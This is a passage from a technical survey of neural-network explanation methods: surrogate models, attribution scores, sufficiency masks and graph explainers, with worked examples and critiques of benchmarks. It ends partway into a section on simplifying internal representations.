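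To check the algebra, Han and colleagues explained 100 outputs of a network that predicted a country's life expectancy from 20 features. For seven of the methods, they computed the scores twice, once with standard software and once by fitting the corresponding surrogate, and the two sets of scores were very similar.

### Different scores for the same output

Suppose the network computes f(x) = x², the explained input is 0.5 and the baseline is 0. The gradient, 2x, is 1 at the input, so gradient times input is 0.5. The gradient averages 0.5 between the baseline and the input, and multiplying this by the distance between them, 0.5, gives an integrated gradient of 0.25. Occlusion also gives 0.25, the drop from f(0.5) to f(0).

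Each score is correct for its own neighbourhood. The gradient shows that raising x by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.01, and gradient times input shows that raising x by 1% raises it by about 0.005. The occlusion score of 0.25 is the drop in output when x falls to zero. As surrogates, the gradient corresponds to the tangent x − 0.25, and occlusion to the line 0.5x, which joins the curve's points at 0 and 0.5. At x = 0.6, where the network's output is 0.36, the tangent gives 0.35 and the occlusion line gives 0.30. At x = 0, the occlusion line is exact but the tangent is off by 0.25.

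Whether a feature seems to matter can depend on whether we use the gradient or integrated gradients. For the network ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − 1) at the point (2, 1), the gradient gives x₁ a score of 0. Integrated gradients from the origin gives it a score of 1, because the second unit outputs 0 for the first half of the path.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey, cites a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same output. Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement is evidence about the model only if the methods share a baseline, a way of perturbing inputs and a definition of an absent feature. Otherwise, the disagreement may only reflect those choices, as it does for x².

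### Scores outside the framework

Some popular scores are not linear surrogates of this kind. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation pass credit backwards through the network using their own rules instead of the chain rule, so two networks that compute the same function can receive different scores. A surrogate fitted to outputs would be identical for both networks. These scores therefore depend on the network's internal construction, which such a surrogate leaves out, but that alone doesn't show that they describe the internal steps correctly.

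Guided backpropagation and DeconvNet also alter the backward pass, but they have the opposite problem of depending too little on the network. According to Sarpong and Commey, Adebayo and colleagues replaced an image classifier's weights with random values and found that the maps from guided backpropagation looked much the same. Han and colleagues also exclude Grad-CAM, which highlights areas of an image using the activations of a late layer, on the grounds that its scores can be independent of the model. The case against Grad-CAM is weaker, because Sarpong and Commey report mixed results for it in the randomisation test.

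Unsigned versions of the gradient scores fall outside the framework because a surrogate with no negative coefficients cannot match a network whose output falls as a feature rises.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Each score describes one neighbourhood, and Han and colleagues prove that no surrogate can do well in all of them unless the network f is itself close to a readable model. Let G be the class of readable models, and let d(f, G) be the smallest worst-case loss that any of them achieves over all possible inputs. However well a surrogate from G fits one neighbourhood of x₀, its worst-case loss in some other neighbourhood is at least d(f, G).

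1. Take the fitted surrogate g and find the input x* at which its loss is largest.
2. Let the new neighbourhood consist of the points on the straight line from x₀ to x*.
3. This neighbourhood contains x*, so the worst loss of g within it equals the worst loss of g over all inputs.
4. Since g belongs to G, that loss cannot be smaller than d(f, G).

For example, let the inputs run from 0 to 1 and measure loss by the absolute error. The best straight line for x² is x − 0.125, which is never off by more than 0.125, so d(f, G) is 0.125. The tangent at 0.5 is very close to x² near that point. At both ends it is off by 0.25, twice the minimum in the theorem.

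The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. Only the worst loss in the new neighbourhood has to be large. The average loss can still be small, and the neighbourhood may include inputs that nobody cares about. The theorem also applies only to a single fitted surrogate. An analyst can refit LIME in the new neighbourhood and get a different surrogate that may do better there, but someone who receives only the original explanation can't.

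*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) has a related result about average loss. Suppose an explanation's average loss is within ε of the true model's on the original population, but exceeds it by δ in some region that few inputs reach. If the population changes so that a share λ of inputs comes from that region, the explanation's average loss exceeds the model's by at least λδ − ε. With δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, moving 10% of the inputs into that region makes the excess at least 0.04.

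### The model-recovery test

Han and colleagues propose a test, which they call model recovery, for choosing among the methods. If the network is itself a readable model, such as a linear formula, the method should return that model exactly for some setting of the noise.

For f(x) = 3x at x = 2, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return 3 and pass. The other five methods return 6, the coefficient times the input, and fail. This looks more like a difference in units than an error, since 6 is how much the output falls when x drops to zero, and dividing it by the input, 2, gives the coefficient. Han and colleagues show that a small change to the loss makes these methods return 3. Information is lost only if the feature's value is zero, because the score is then zero whatever the coefficient is.

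Methods that only keep or remove features can also miss a feature's local effect, and changing units does not fix this. If the network computes sin(πx) and the explained input is x = 1, the output is 0 whether the feature is kept or set to 0. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion therefore give the feature a score of 0, although the slope at that point is −π.

Han and colleagues recommend noise-adding methods for continuous features and feature-removing methods for yes-or-no features. They consider none of the eight methods suitable for features with several discrete values and suggest designing a new one.

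They first ran the recovery test on a linear regression for the life-expectancy data, and the results matched the algebra. Their more useful experiment compared the methods on a network with three hidden layers. They disturbed the features that each method scored lowest and measured how much the output changed, assuming that unimportant features should have little effect. When they set the features to zero, the five methods that return the coefficient times the input did best. When they added Gaussian noise, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. The ranking therefore depended on the kind of disturbance, and a benchmark that uses only one kind will favour the methods that match it.

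The network in this experiment was probably close to linear. Its mean squared error on the test data was 0.000082, compared with 0.000098 for linear regression. The experiment therefore shows little about how the methods compare on strongly curved functions.

### What a user can conclude from a score

A score can be correct for its neighbourhood and still not answer the user's question. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) show that, for moderately rich classes of models, methods such as integrated gradients and SHAP can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The result applies to methods whose scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output, and whose scores for a sum of models are the sums of the individual models' scores.

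For example, the functions x² and 1.5x − 2x² both equal 0 at 0 and 0.25 at 0.5, so integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives both a score of 0.25 at 0.5. But raising x slightly above 0.5 increases x² and decreases the other function. Querying the network at 0.51 would show the direction. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly find that repeated queries can outperform complex scores when the question is specific.

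Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask what an explanation of a model's output at a single input x₀ adds to the output itself. They start with the class of functions that the user considers possible. Learning the output at x₀ eliminates some of them, and learning the explanation may eliminate more. They then draw a random sample of other inputs and call the explanation informative if, with positive probability, it rules out some combination of outputs on that sample that was still possible given the output at x₀ alone.

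Suppose the output at 0.5 is 0.25 and the gradient there is 1. If the user already knows that the function is a straight line, the output and gradient determine it completely, as x − 0.25. If it could be any differentiable function, the gradient doesn't rule out any combination of outputs at a finite sample of other inputs. Any smooth curve through the point can be bent to have slope 1 at 0.5 within an interval too small to contain any of the sampled inputs, which leaves its values at those inputs unchanged.

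The same argument works even if the user knows that the function stays very close to some straight line, because small ripples can have any slope. A limit on how steep the function can be doesn't help either, unless there is also a limit on how quickly the slope changes. If the slope changes by at most 2 per unit of x, as it does for x², the output at 0.6 must be within 0.01 of the tangent's value of 0.35.

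Günther and colleagues prove similar results for three other kinds of explanation. An anchor is a rule that covers the explained input, along with the share of inputs it covers that get the same label. A counterfactual is another input that gets a different label.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the function could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | the slope and its rate of change have known limits |
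| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor with exceptions | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit |
| Counterfactual | a decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the tree's depth has a known limit, or no closer counterfactual exists |

The result for SHAP is the least obvious, since SHAP uses outputs far from the explained input. But SHAP values depend only on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the explained input. A deep enough tree can put each sampled input in its own tiny leaf that contains none of these inputs. A tree of limited depth has a limited number of leaves, so it cannot do this for a large enough sample. All the negative results also hold for any finite number of explanations, provided that anchors do not overlap.

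This definition is strict because it counts only what an explanation rules out with certainty. An anchor that holds for 99% of the inputs it covers is uninformative for trees of unlimited depth, since the exceptions could include any finite sample, but it would still be very useful for guessing the label of a random covered input. Günther and colleagues leave conclusions that hold only with high probability to future work. The definition is also lenient, because an explanation counts as informative even if it restricts the outputs only in one tiny region. Günther and colleagues regard informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

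A surrogate with a proven region meets this standard without any assumption about the rest of the function. For the two-unit network at (2, 1), the gradient (0, 1) alone does not restrict the output at any other input if we assume only that the function is differentiable near that point. If we know that the surrogate x₂ + 1 is exact within a distance of 1 from (2, 1), we know the output at every input in that disc.

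### Region, intercept and error

Sarpong and Commey write the surrogate behind most scores as

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ,

where zᵢ is 1 if feature i has its actual value and 0 if it has its baseline value. The intercept φ₀ is the output at the baseline, and the other coefficients are the scores. A chart of scores usually leaves out the intercept, the region and the error.

Without the region, a reader can't tell what the scores compare. Sarpong and Commey give the example of the function x₁x₂ at (1, 1). Integrated gradients gives each feature 0.5 if the baseline is (0, 0), but gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂ if the baseline is (1, 0). The reader also can't tell how much of the data the scores apply to, and it may be very little. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, describe a simple classifier for data on three concentric spheres. In high dimensions,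 any linear explanation that fits it even moderately well covers only an extremely small share of the data.

The film review shows why the intercept matters. KernelSHAP and equally weighted LIME give the film review's two words the same scores, but KernelSHAP's intercept is 0.6 and LIME's is 0.5. As a result, KernelSHAP's formula is exact for the full review and the empty text but off by 0.2 for each single word, while LIME's is off by 0.1 for all four texts.

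Measuring the error requires predictions at inputs other than the one being explained. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) point out in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* that a LIME explanation gives these predictions directly because it is a function with an intercept and slopes. SHAP values describe only a single input. They always sum to the output minus the average output, so made-up values with the same sum would reproduce the output equally well.

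Selbæk and Hammer tested SHAP on new inputs by pooling the values from many inputs into one curve per feature, then adding the curves. This turns the scores into a surrogate whose error an analyst can measure. On 13 real data sets, these surrogates reproduced the models better than a control that applied the same averaging directly to the models' outputs. The control is at a disadvantage when features are correlated, because it counts their shared effect more than once. Still, the result suggests that many scores together can provide useful information about a real model, even if they rule out nothing with certainty.

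Sarpong and Commey propose that studies report ten things along with their scores:

1. the model and the exact output explained, such as a probability or a raw score;
2. what counts as a feature, and any processing of the scores before display;
3. the baseline;
4. the meaning of an absent feature, or the distribution of perturbed inputs;
5. the path from the baseline, or the method of sampling sets of features;
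6. the formal properties that the method satisfies;
7. the number of samples, the random seeds and the approximation error;
8. the result of a test that randomises the model's weights or the training labels;
9. one measure of faithfulness and one of stability;
10. the known failure modes that apply.

They offer the list as a proposal rather than an agreed standard. The baseline, the meaning of absence and the path or sampling method largely specify the region. The list omits the intercept, although anyone with access to the model can compute it from the baseline.

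Faithfulness needs more care than the list suggests. In one worked example, SHAP scores for a credit-risk model have an "infidelity" of 0.012 under Gaussian noise. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the change in output that the scores predict and the actual change. The figure is hard to judge without knowing how much the output varies, and SHAP scores do not describe responses to small noise. For example, lowering x from 0.5 to 0.4 lowers x² by 0.09. The infidelity formula multiplies the score by the change in x, so the gradient of 1 predicts a drop of 0.1, while the SHAP score of 0.25 predicts a drop of only 0.025, even though 0.25 is exactly the drop from removing x altogether. Selbæk and Hammer also found that infidelity failed to detect explanations whose effects they had randomly shuffled.

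## How do surrogates compare with explanations that mask the input?

A mask marks part of an input as sufficient for the network's output. If a classifier labels a photograph "truck", a mask might keep only the upper half of the truck. This implies that the network will still output "truck" when something neutral replaces the rest of the image. A mask contains no model of its own, and we check it by running the network again on the masked input.

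### Searching for a mask

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, give each pixel u a number m(u) between 0 (delete) and 1 (keep). A deleted pixel turns into a constant colour, random noise or a blurred version of itself. Let f_c be the network's score for the class c and Φ(x₀; m) the image x₀ after masking. They define two searches:

- The preservation search minimises λ·Σ m(u) − f_c(Φ(x₀; m)), which keeps as little as possible while the score stays high.
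- The deletion search minimises λ·Σ (1 − m(u)) + f_c(Φ(x₀; m)), which deletes as little as possible while making the score drop.

Because m(u) can take any value between 0 and 1, gradient descent can improve the mask in small steps, usually 300. Doing so requires access to the network's gradients as well as its outputs.

The search can also exploit quirks of the network. One of Fong and Vedaldi's deletion masks added fine swirls along the rim of a cup. Another put sharp marks in the sky and left the object, a pole, in place. Both lowered the score, but neither shows what the network uses in ordinary photographs. To discourage such patterns, Fong and Vedaldi optimise a coarse mask of 28 by 28 cells, penalise differences between neighbouring cells, and average the score over small random shifts of the image.

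An advantage of masks is that other people can test them directly. A rival method highlighted a truck's rear bumper as important, but when Fong and Vedaldi obscured the bumper, the network's score for "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850.

### Masks on graphs

A graph neural network takes as input a set of nodes joined by edges, such as people and their friendships. Each layer updates each node's numbers using its neighbours' numbers, so with three layers the output for one node depends on nodes up to three steps away. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) looks for a small part of this neighbourhood that preserves the prediction.

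It maximises the mutual information between the predicted label Y and the kept subgraph G_S with its node features X_S:

H(Y) − H(Y | G_S, X_S),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is fixed once the network is trained, so the task is to find the subgraph on which the network is least uncertain. Trying every subgraph would take too long. GNNExplainer instead multiplies each edge by a number between 0 and 1 and adjusts these numbers by gradient descent, with penalties for large masks and for values that are neither near 0 nor near 1. It then drops the edges with low values. A second mask selects node features in the same way.

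Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) point out in *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models* that this objective rewards confidence rather than agreement with the original output. If the network gives its label a probability of 0.6, a subgraph that raises this to 0.99 scores better than one that leaves it at 0.6. The higher-scoring subgraph would mislead someone who wants to know why the network was unsure.

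An advantage of masks is that they can represent parts of the input that work only in combination. Ying and colleagues give the example of an edge that matters only when another path completes a cycle. A sum of separate contributions can't express this dependence, but a mask can keep the whole cycle so that the network combines its parts.

### OR and AND

Two small networks show what each kind of explanation leaves out. Both take two inputs, each 0 or 1. The first computes OR, so it outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. The second computes AND, so it outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. We explain the output at (1, 1), where both networks output 1, using 0 as the baseline.

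| Explanation | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley scores | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Smallest part to keep | either input | both inputs |
| Smallest part to delete | both inputs | either input |
| Rule surrogate | 1 if either input is 1, otherwise 0 | 1 if both inputs are 1, otherwise 0 |

For OR, whichever input switches on first raises the output by 1, and the other adds nothing. For AND, the first adds nothing, and the second raises the output by 1. Averaging over the two orders gives each input 0.5 in both networks. The intercept is 0 for both, since both networks output 0 at the baseline. The Shapley formula therefore predicts 0.5 at (1, 0) for both, but the true outputs are 1 for OR and 0 for AND.

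The masks distinguish the two functions, but a mask that keeps x₁ would also be the smallest mask for a network that copies x₁ and ignores x₂. That network outputs 0 at (0, 1), where OR outputs 1, and only the rule shows which of the two functions the network computes. For AND, a reader who knows that no smaller mask works can deduce all four outputs, but only because there are so few inputs. In general, a smallest mask with k features shows that one set of k features is enough and that no smaller set is. It doesn't show whether other sets of k or more features are enough, or how the network behaves when features take values other than the original and the baseline.

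The rule's advantage depends on its fidelity, which has to be tested on many inputs because the rule covers many. A mask's prediction comes from the real network, so one query can confirm it.

### Three definitions of sufficiency

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, distinguish three versions of the claim that a set S of kept features is sufficient:

- **Baseline:** the label stays the same when all other features take fixed baseline values.
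- **Probabilistic:** the label stays the same with probability at least 1 − δ when the other features take random values from a stated distribution.
- **Robust:** the label stays the same for every combination of values of the other features within a stated range.

The choice matters for the review "delightfully grim". If outputs above 0.5 count as positive, the network labels every version positive except "grim" alone. Even the blank text is positive, so the smallest baseline-sufficient set is empty. If each word outside S is present half the time, the empty set preserves the label only three-quarters of the time. With δ = 0.1, the smallest sufficient set is then "delightfully", which also satisfies the robust definition over these four versions.

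The example also shows that adding features to a sufficient set can make it insufficient, because keeping no words preserves the label but keeping only "grim" changes it.

Finding the smallest sufficient set is hard under all three definitions. Bassan and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks the problem is NP-complete with a fixed baseline and, on standard assumptions, harder for the other two. With a fixed baseline, it is NP-hard in general even to guarantee a set within a factor of n^0.99 of the smallest, where n is the number of features. For 1,000 features, that would allow a set more than 900 times too large. These are worst-case results, and practical searches often return small sets. But when a search returns 40 pixels, there is usually no proof that a different set of 10 would not have been enough.

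### What replaces the removed part

A mask's validity depends on what replaces the hidden part of the input. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) describes a hypothetical network that distinguishes cows from camels without using the sky. Painting the sky a uniform colour may still change the network's output, because it was not trained on such images. The search for a mask would then keep the sky, even though the network does not use it in real photographs.

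Their definition of a mask therefore includes the distribution Q that supplies the replacement values. The mask is the smallest part of the input that can be kept so that the network's probabilities change by at most ε on average when samples from Q replace the input outside the mask. An unsuitable Q makes the masks larger, and some networks may have no Q that gives small masks.

Bhalla and colleagues respond by changing the network. Their method, DiET, copies the original network, then alternates between finding small masks for the copy and retraining the copy to give the same outputs with and without the masked-out parts of the input. The retraining also penalises outputs that differ from the original network's. On three image data sets, the copy gave the same label as the original for at least 99.5% of unmasked images.

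In one test, Bhalla and colleagues planted a faint patch of noise in every healthy chest X-ray, and the network came to rely on it completely. The overlap between DiET's masks and the patch, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area, was 0.82. The best gradient-based method scored 0.53, and three others scored below 0.05. This is strong evidence that DiET can find a planted cue, but its masks describe the copy rather than the original network. Like a surrogate, the copy only imitates the original, though it is no easier to interpret. The two agree on intact images, but that doesn't show that the masks would work on the original, which wasn't trained to handle images with missing parts.

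### Training a network to supply its own masks

Bassan and colleagues go further and train the network to produce a mask along with each prediction. The network has a second output with one number per feature, and the features above 0.5 form S. During training, the network runs once on the full input and once on a version that keeps only S. The loss is

L_pred + λ·L_faith + ξ·L_card,

where the three terms penalise wrong predictions, changes of label after masking, and large masks.

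On handwritten digits, with black replacing the removed pixels, these masks kept 24% of the image and preserved the label in 97% of cases. The best of three search methods, applied to an ordinary network, preserved it in 46%. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the masks kept 39% of the text and preserved the label 96% of the time, while a search method called SIS kept 13% and preserved the label 49% of the time. On film reviews, SIS did about as well as the masks, preserving 98% of labels with slightly less of the text. Producing a mask took about a millisecond for text, while the searches took between 15 and 161 seconds on average. With these replacements, the extra training lowered accuracy by about one percentage point or less.

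The results for robust sufficiency are harder to interpret because pixels outside S could change by at most 0.12, which left most of the image visible. On digits, SIS kept 2.35% of the pixels and a version of Fong and Vedaldi's method kept 40%, yet both preserved about 98% of labels. The network's tolerance of small changes probably explains most of this, and testing an empty mask would show how much it explains.

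Joint training also introduces a risk that searching for masks on a fixed network avoids. The network learns to choose the mask and to predict from the masked input together, so the choice of mask could come to encode the answer. For example, the network could keep the first words of positive reviews and the last words of negative ones. It could then predict every label from the positions of the kept words, and the masks would not show which words mattered.

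### Calibrating the size of a mask

Alkhatib and Lowry (2025), in *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers*, leave the network unchanged and turn existing importance scores into masks. For each held-out image, they find the highest threshold at which keeping only the pixels that score at or above it preserves the label. They then choose a common threshold that is at or below the individual thresholds of about 95% of these images. For a new image, the mask keeps every pixel that scores at or above the common threshold. They also tried keeping whole patches of similar pixels, which gave less fragmented masks.

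Under their theorem, a mask has at most a 5% chance of leaving out a feature needed to preserve the label. In practice, the masks often preserved fewer than 95% of labels. The best-performing scores came from a method called FastSHAP. With these scores and patches instead of pixels, the masks preserved between 91.2% and 96.6% of labels, depending on the data set, and fell below 95% on four of six data sets. With single pixels, they fell below 95% on five of six. The 91.2% rate came from 2,733 test photographs of pets, so chance is unlikely to explain the shortfall.

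A gap in the proof probably contributes. The calibration makes it likely that the mask contains a sufficient set, but adding features to a sufficient set can make it insufficient, as with "grim". The proof assumes that this doesn't happen.

The masks also varied greatly in size. Patch-based masks kept 27% of the image on one set of animal photographs but 90% on a set of flowers, where they excluded too little to explain much.

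### Distill n' Explain

*Distill n' Explain* (Pereira, Nascimento and colleagues, 2023) combines a surrogate with a mask. Its method, DnX, first fits a simple graph network to the original network, then looks for the nodes that are important to the simple one. It needs only the original network's outputs.

The surrogate has no ReLUs or other nonlinear steps between its layers, so all the layers collapse into one formula:

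Ŷ = softmax(Ã^L X Θ).

X holds the features of every node, Θ holds the learned weights, and L is the number of layers. The matrix Ã records the links between nodes, including a link from each node to itself, scaled to account for how many neighbours the nodes have. The entry of Ã^L for nodes i and j measures how strongly paths of up to L steps connect them.

Fitting minimises the KL divergence from the network's probabilities to the surrogate's, added up over all nodes. For a given node i, the surrogate's raw scores are a sum of contributions, one from each node j within L steps:

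Zᵢ = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, with cⱼ = (Ã^L)ᵢⱼ Xⱼ Θ,

plus a constant if the surrogate has one. Pereira and colleagues extract an explanation from this sum in two ways.

1. DnX gives each node a weight eⱼ and minimises ‖Σ (eⱼ − 1)cⱼ‖², the squared change in the scores when the weights are applied. Setting every weight to 1 would make the change zero and explain nothing, so the weights must be non-negative and add up to 1. This is a convex problem, which means that gradient methods can find the best solution without getting stuck in a worse one.
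2. FastDnX skips the optimisation and scores each node by the dot product of cⱼ and the total, ignoring any constant.

Suppose the network outputs a single raw score, to which three nodes contribute 3, 1 and 0. FastDnX gives them 12, 4 and 0, in proportion to their contributions. DnX puts all the weight on the first node, because any other choice moves the weighted sum further from the total of 4. With several classes, the contributions are vectors, and DnX may spread the weight over more than one node.

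### How far the explanation carries over to the network

An explanation of the surrogate is useful only if it also holds for the network. Pereira and colleagues measure unfaithfulness as the average change in a model's output probabilities when the explanation's weights are applied to a node's neighbourhood and to noisy versions of it. They prove that

unfaithfulness to the network ≤ γ‖Δ‖ + 2α.

The first term bounds the unfaithfulness to the surrogate. Δ is the change that the weights make to the node's row of Ã^L, and γ depends on the surrogate's weights, the features and the noise. α bounds the distance between the surrogate's probabilities and the network's.

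The factor of 2 is there because the surrogate's output can differ from the network's by up to α on the full neighbourhood and by up to α again on the weighted one. Applying the explanation changes the surrogate's output by at most the first term on average. If the first term is 0.05 and α is 0.1, the network's output changes by at most 0.05 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.25 on average.

The last step requires α to hold on weighted and noisy graphs, but DnX fits the surrogate only on the original graph. An analyst can't use a small error measured there in the bound without also checking the error on the altered graphs. The bound is also uninformative once α exceeds about 0.71, because two sets of probabilities are never more than √2 apart.

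### Accuracy and speed

Pereira and colleagues compared their methods with GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and PGMExplainer. PGExplainer trains a small network to predict edge masks from the original network's hidden activations. PGMExplainer only queries the original network and fits a probabilistic model of how perturbing each node affects the output.

Most of the tests used synthetic graphs. Each consists of a random graph or a tree with many copies of a small pattern, such as a five-node house, attached to it. A neural network learns to classify the nodes, and the benchmark treats the nodes of an attached pattern as the correct explanation for any node in that pattern. The table gives the percentage of these nodes that each method recovered for a three-layer network. The "no network" column is a control that ranks nodes by the entries of Ã³, without using the neural network. The last column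 is the percentage of nodes for which DnX's surrogate gave the same label as the neural network.

| Graph | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | PGMExplainer | DnX | FastDnX | No network | Surrogate agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-House | 77.5 | 95.0 | 97.9 | 97.7 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 94.2 |
| BA-Community | 64.7 | 70.6 | 92.2 | 94.6 | 95.4 | 98.1 | 86.6 |
| BA-Grids | 89.2 | 86.2 | 88.6 | 89.8 | 93.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
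| BA-Bottle | 73.3 | 98.2 | 97.5 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.5 |
| Tree-Cycles | 77.2 | 92.4 | 94.1 | 83.3 | 87.3 | 95.9 | 97.7 |
| Tree-Grids | 71.1 | 76.7 | 86.8 | 80.2 | 85.0 | 90.4 | 98.0 |

FastDnX scored highest of the five explainers on the four graphs built on random networks. It scored lower than PGMExplainer on both graphs built on trees, by nearly 7 points on Tree-Cycles, where it also scored lower than PGExplainer. When it explained two other types of neural network, its score on Tree-Cycles dropped to about 76%.

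Two real graphs record how much Bitcoin traders trust one another, and experts supplied the correct explanations. When the methods could choose from all nodes within three steps, 95.8% of DnX's top three nodes were correct on the first graph and 94.8% on the second. The best competing method scored 81.5% and 82.4%.

The surrogate methods were also much faster. Fitting a surrogate took 3 to 32 seconds per graph, and the same surrogate could be used for every later explanation. Even when a share of the fitting time was counted in each explanation, FastDnX was more than 40,000 times as fast as PGMExplainer on the Bitcoin graphs and at least 200 times as fast as the other baselines.

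Pereira and colleagues also measured how the network's accuracy changes when it sees only the explanation. On Tree-Cycles, the change was −0.23 for DnX and between −0.68 and −0.83 for the three rivals. They interpret negative values as improvements, but the network already classified 97.8% of nodes correctly, so its accuracy could not have risen by 0.8. Either the sign or the figures must be wrong, so these results are a poor reason to discount the loss on Tree-Cycles.

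### A winner that ignores the network

The control scored highest on all six graphs, although it would give the same answer for any network, including an untrained one. A high score on these benchmarks therefore doesn't show that an explainer has learned anything about the network.

The benchmarks are easy because the attached patterns stand out. On the four graphs built on random networks, pattern nodes and other nodes have almost entirely different numbers of neighbours, so an explainer that detects this difference will do well. On the two trees the numbers overlap, and these are the graphs where FastDnX lost.

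This also explains how DnX scored so well on BA-Community with a surrogate that disagreed with the network on 13.4% of nodes. The surrogate confused many pattern nodes with one another but almost always distinguished them from other nodes, which is all the benchmark tests. On Tree-Cycles, a surrogate with 97.7% agreement produced explanations that scored worse on the same measure. The scores therefore can't confirm the idea behind the bound, that a closer surrogate yields a more faithful explanation.

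A benchmark of this kind can even penalise a faithful explainer. If the network recognises a house by its roof alone, the faithful explanation is the roof, but the benchmark's correct answer is the whole house. Pereira and colleagues also tested FastDnX on two data sets that Faber and colleagues designed to avoid such problems. It scored 94.0% and 99.5%, and a similar ranking that ignores the network scored 93.0% and 99.6%.

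### Comparisons without a planted answer

Wang and colleagues compared surrogates with masks using a form of infidelity that can be computed without knowing the correct explanation. They altered the graph at random and measured the squared difference between the predicted and actual changes in the network's output. To get a prediction from a mask, they ran the network on the masked graph. Their own surrogate, KEC, sums one term for each distance from the explained node, so it is linear in the node features but not in the edges.

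Wang and colleagues randomly removed edges, each with probability 0.5, from Cora, a graph of scientific papers and citations. The error was 0.06 for KEC, 0.45 for a linear surrogate, 0.53 for GNNExplainer and 0.75 for PGExplainer. On a synthetic graph with house-shaped motifs, the linear surrogate did best, with an error of 0.33, ahead of KEC at 0.50 and both masks. The comparison is biased towards surrogates, since Wang and colleagues fit KEC to minimise this error, while a mask only has to preserve one output. It still confirms that a part of the graph sufficient to preserve an output is a poor guide to what happens when the graph changes.

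When GNNExplainer kept its low-scoring edges at reduced strength instead of dropping them, its error on Cora fell from 0.53 to 0.11. These edges were unnecessary for the label, but the network still responded to them. Keeping them did not improve results on the synthetic graph, so tests on synthetic graphs alone would not have revealed this effect. Wang and colleagues also found that GNNExplainer and PGExplainer seemed to locate relevant edges even in poorly trained versions of the network, which suggests that their masks partly reflect the graph rather than the network.

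Researchers have since looked for better tests. *B-cos GNNs* (2026) excludes data sets that a network can solve without combining node features with the graph's structure. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) finds that different explainers pick out different patterns, both in synthetic graphs and in breast-cancer data, and proposes a consensus score. A consensus won't help if the explainers are biased towards the same features of the graph.

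In the largest recent comparison, *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) tested 8 explainers on 10 tasks, with about two million explanations and no planted answers. They measured faithfulness by pertinence, which is how often the network's output falls further when edges are removed or features replaced in order of importance than in a random order. A random ranking would score about 0.5 at most, since ties count as failures. No explainer was best on everything, and several popular ones gave nearly the same explanation each time but had very low pertinence.

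Pertinence depends on the network's responses, which is a clear improvement on counting pattern nodes. But the result still depends on what replaces the removed part, and a random order is a weak baseline. Nearby nodes usually affect a prediction more than distant ones, so ranking nodes by distance might well beat a random order without using the network at all. Including that ranking as a control would show how much of an explainer's score comes from the graph alone.

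## Can a surrogate be fitted to part of a network's internal representation?

Most of the surrogates so far approximate a network all the way from input to output. An analyst can also simplify what happens at one layer and leave the rest of the network in place. To do this, the analyst first splits the network f into an encoder g, which turns an input into hidden activations, and a head h, which turns those activations into an output, so that f(x) = h(g(x)). The analyst then takes three steps.

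1. Run the encoder on a sample of inputs and record the activations.
2. Replace each input's activations with a simpler version, such as one that varies in only a few directions.
3. Run the head on the simpler version and compare its output with the original output.

The directions that remain form a representation subspace. The usual measures of fidelity still apply, and so does the need to state a region. A close match shows that these few directions are enough to produce the output on that region. It does not show how the encoder computes them. (Swapping the activations in a subspace between two inputs is a stricter test of what the subspace does.)

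### Keeping the directions that vary most

The most common simplification is principal component analysis. The first principal component is the direction in which the recorded activations vary most, the next is the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. If m is the average activation vector and v₁ to vₖ are the first k components, each of length 1, the simplified version of an activation vector a is

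â = m + Σ (vᵢ · (a − m)) vᵢ.

No other choice of k directions preserves more variance. But the calculation doesn't use the head, so it can discard a direction that the output depends on.

Suppose the activations consist of two independent numbers, s with a variance of 100 and t with a variance of 1, both symmetric around zero. The head outputs "yes" if t is positive and "no" otherwise. The first principal component is s, and keeping only s preserves about 99% of the variance. But this sets t to 0 for every input, so the head always outputs "no" and agrees with the original network only half the time. Keeping only t preserves about 1% of the variance, yet the head's output stays the same for every input.

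Now suppose that t always equals s/10 in the recorded sample. The variances are still 100 and 1, but all the points lie on one line, so a single component preserves all the variance and every output. For a new input with s = 5 and t = −1, the nearest point on the line is about (4.85, 0.49), so the head outputs "yes" where the network outputs "no", an error that no test on the recorded sample could have revealed.

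### Brackets and code

Trained networks show similar failures. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) compares small transformers with simplified versions of them on familiar and new kinds of input.

The first task used strings of balanced brackets, such as "([]){}", with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. A two-layer transformer learned to predict the next bracket. To predict the type of a closing bracket, it has to find the most recent bracket that is still open, which it does using attention. Each position in the string produces a list of numbers called a query, and each position it can look back on has another list called a key. More information flows from positions whose keys match the query better. The trained networks appeared to use their first layer to work out how deeply each bracket was nested, and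 their second to look back to the last open bracket at the right depth.

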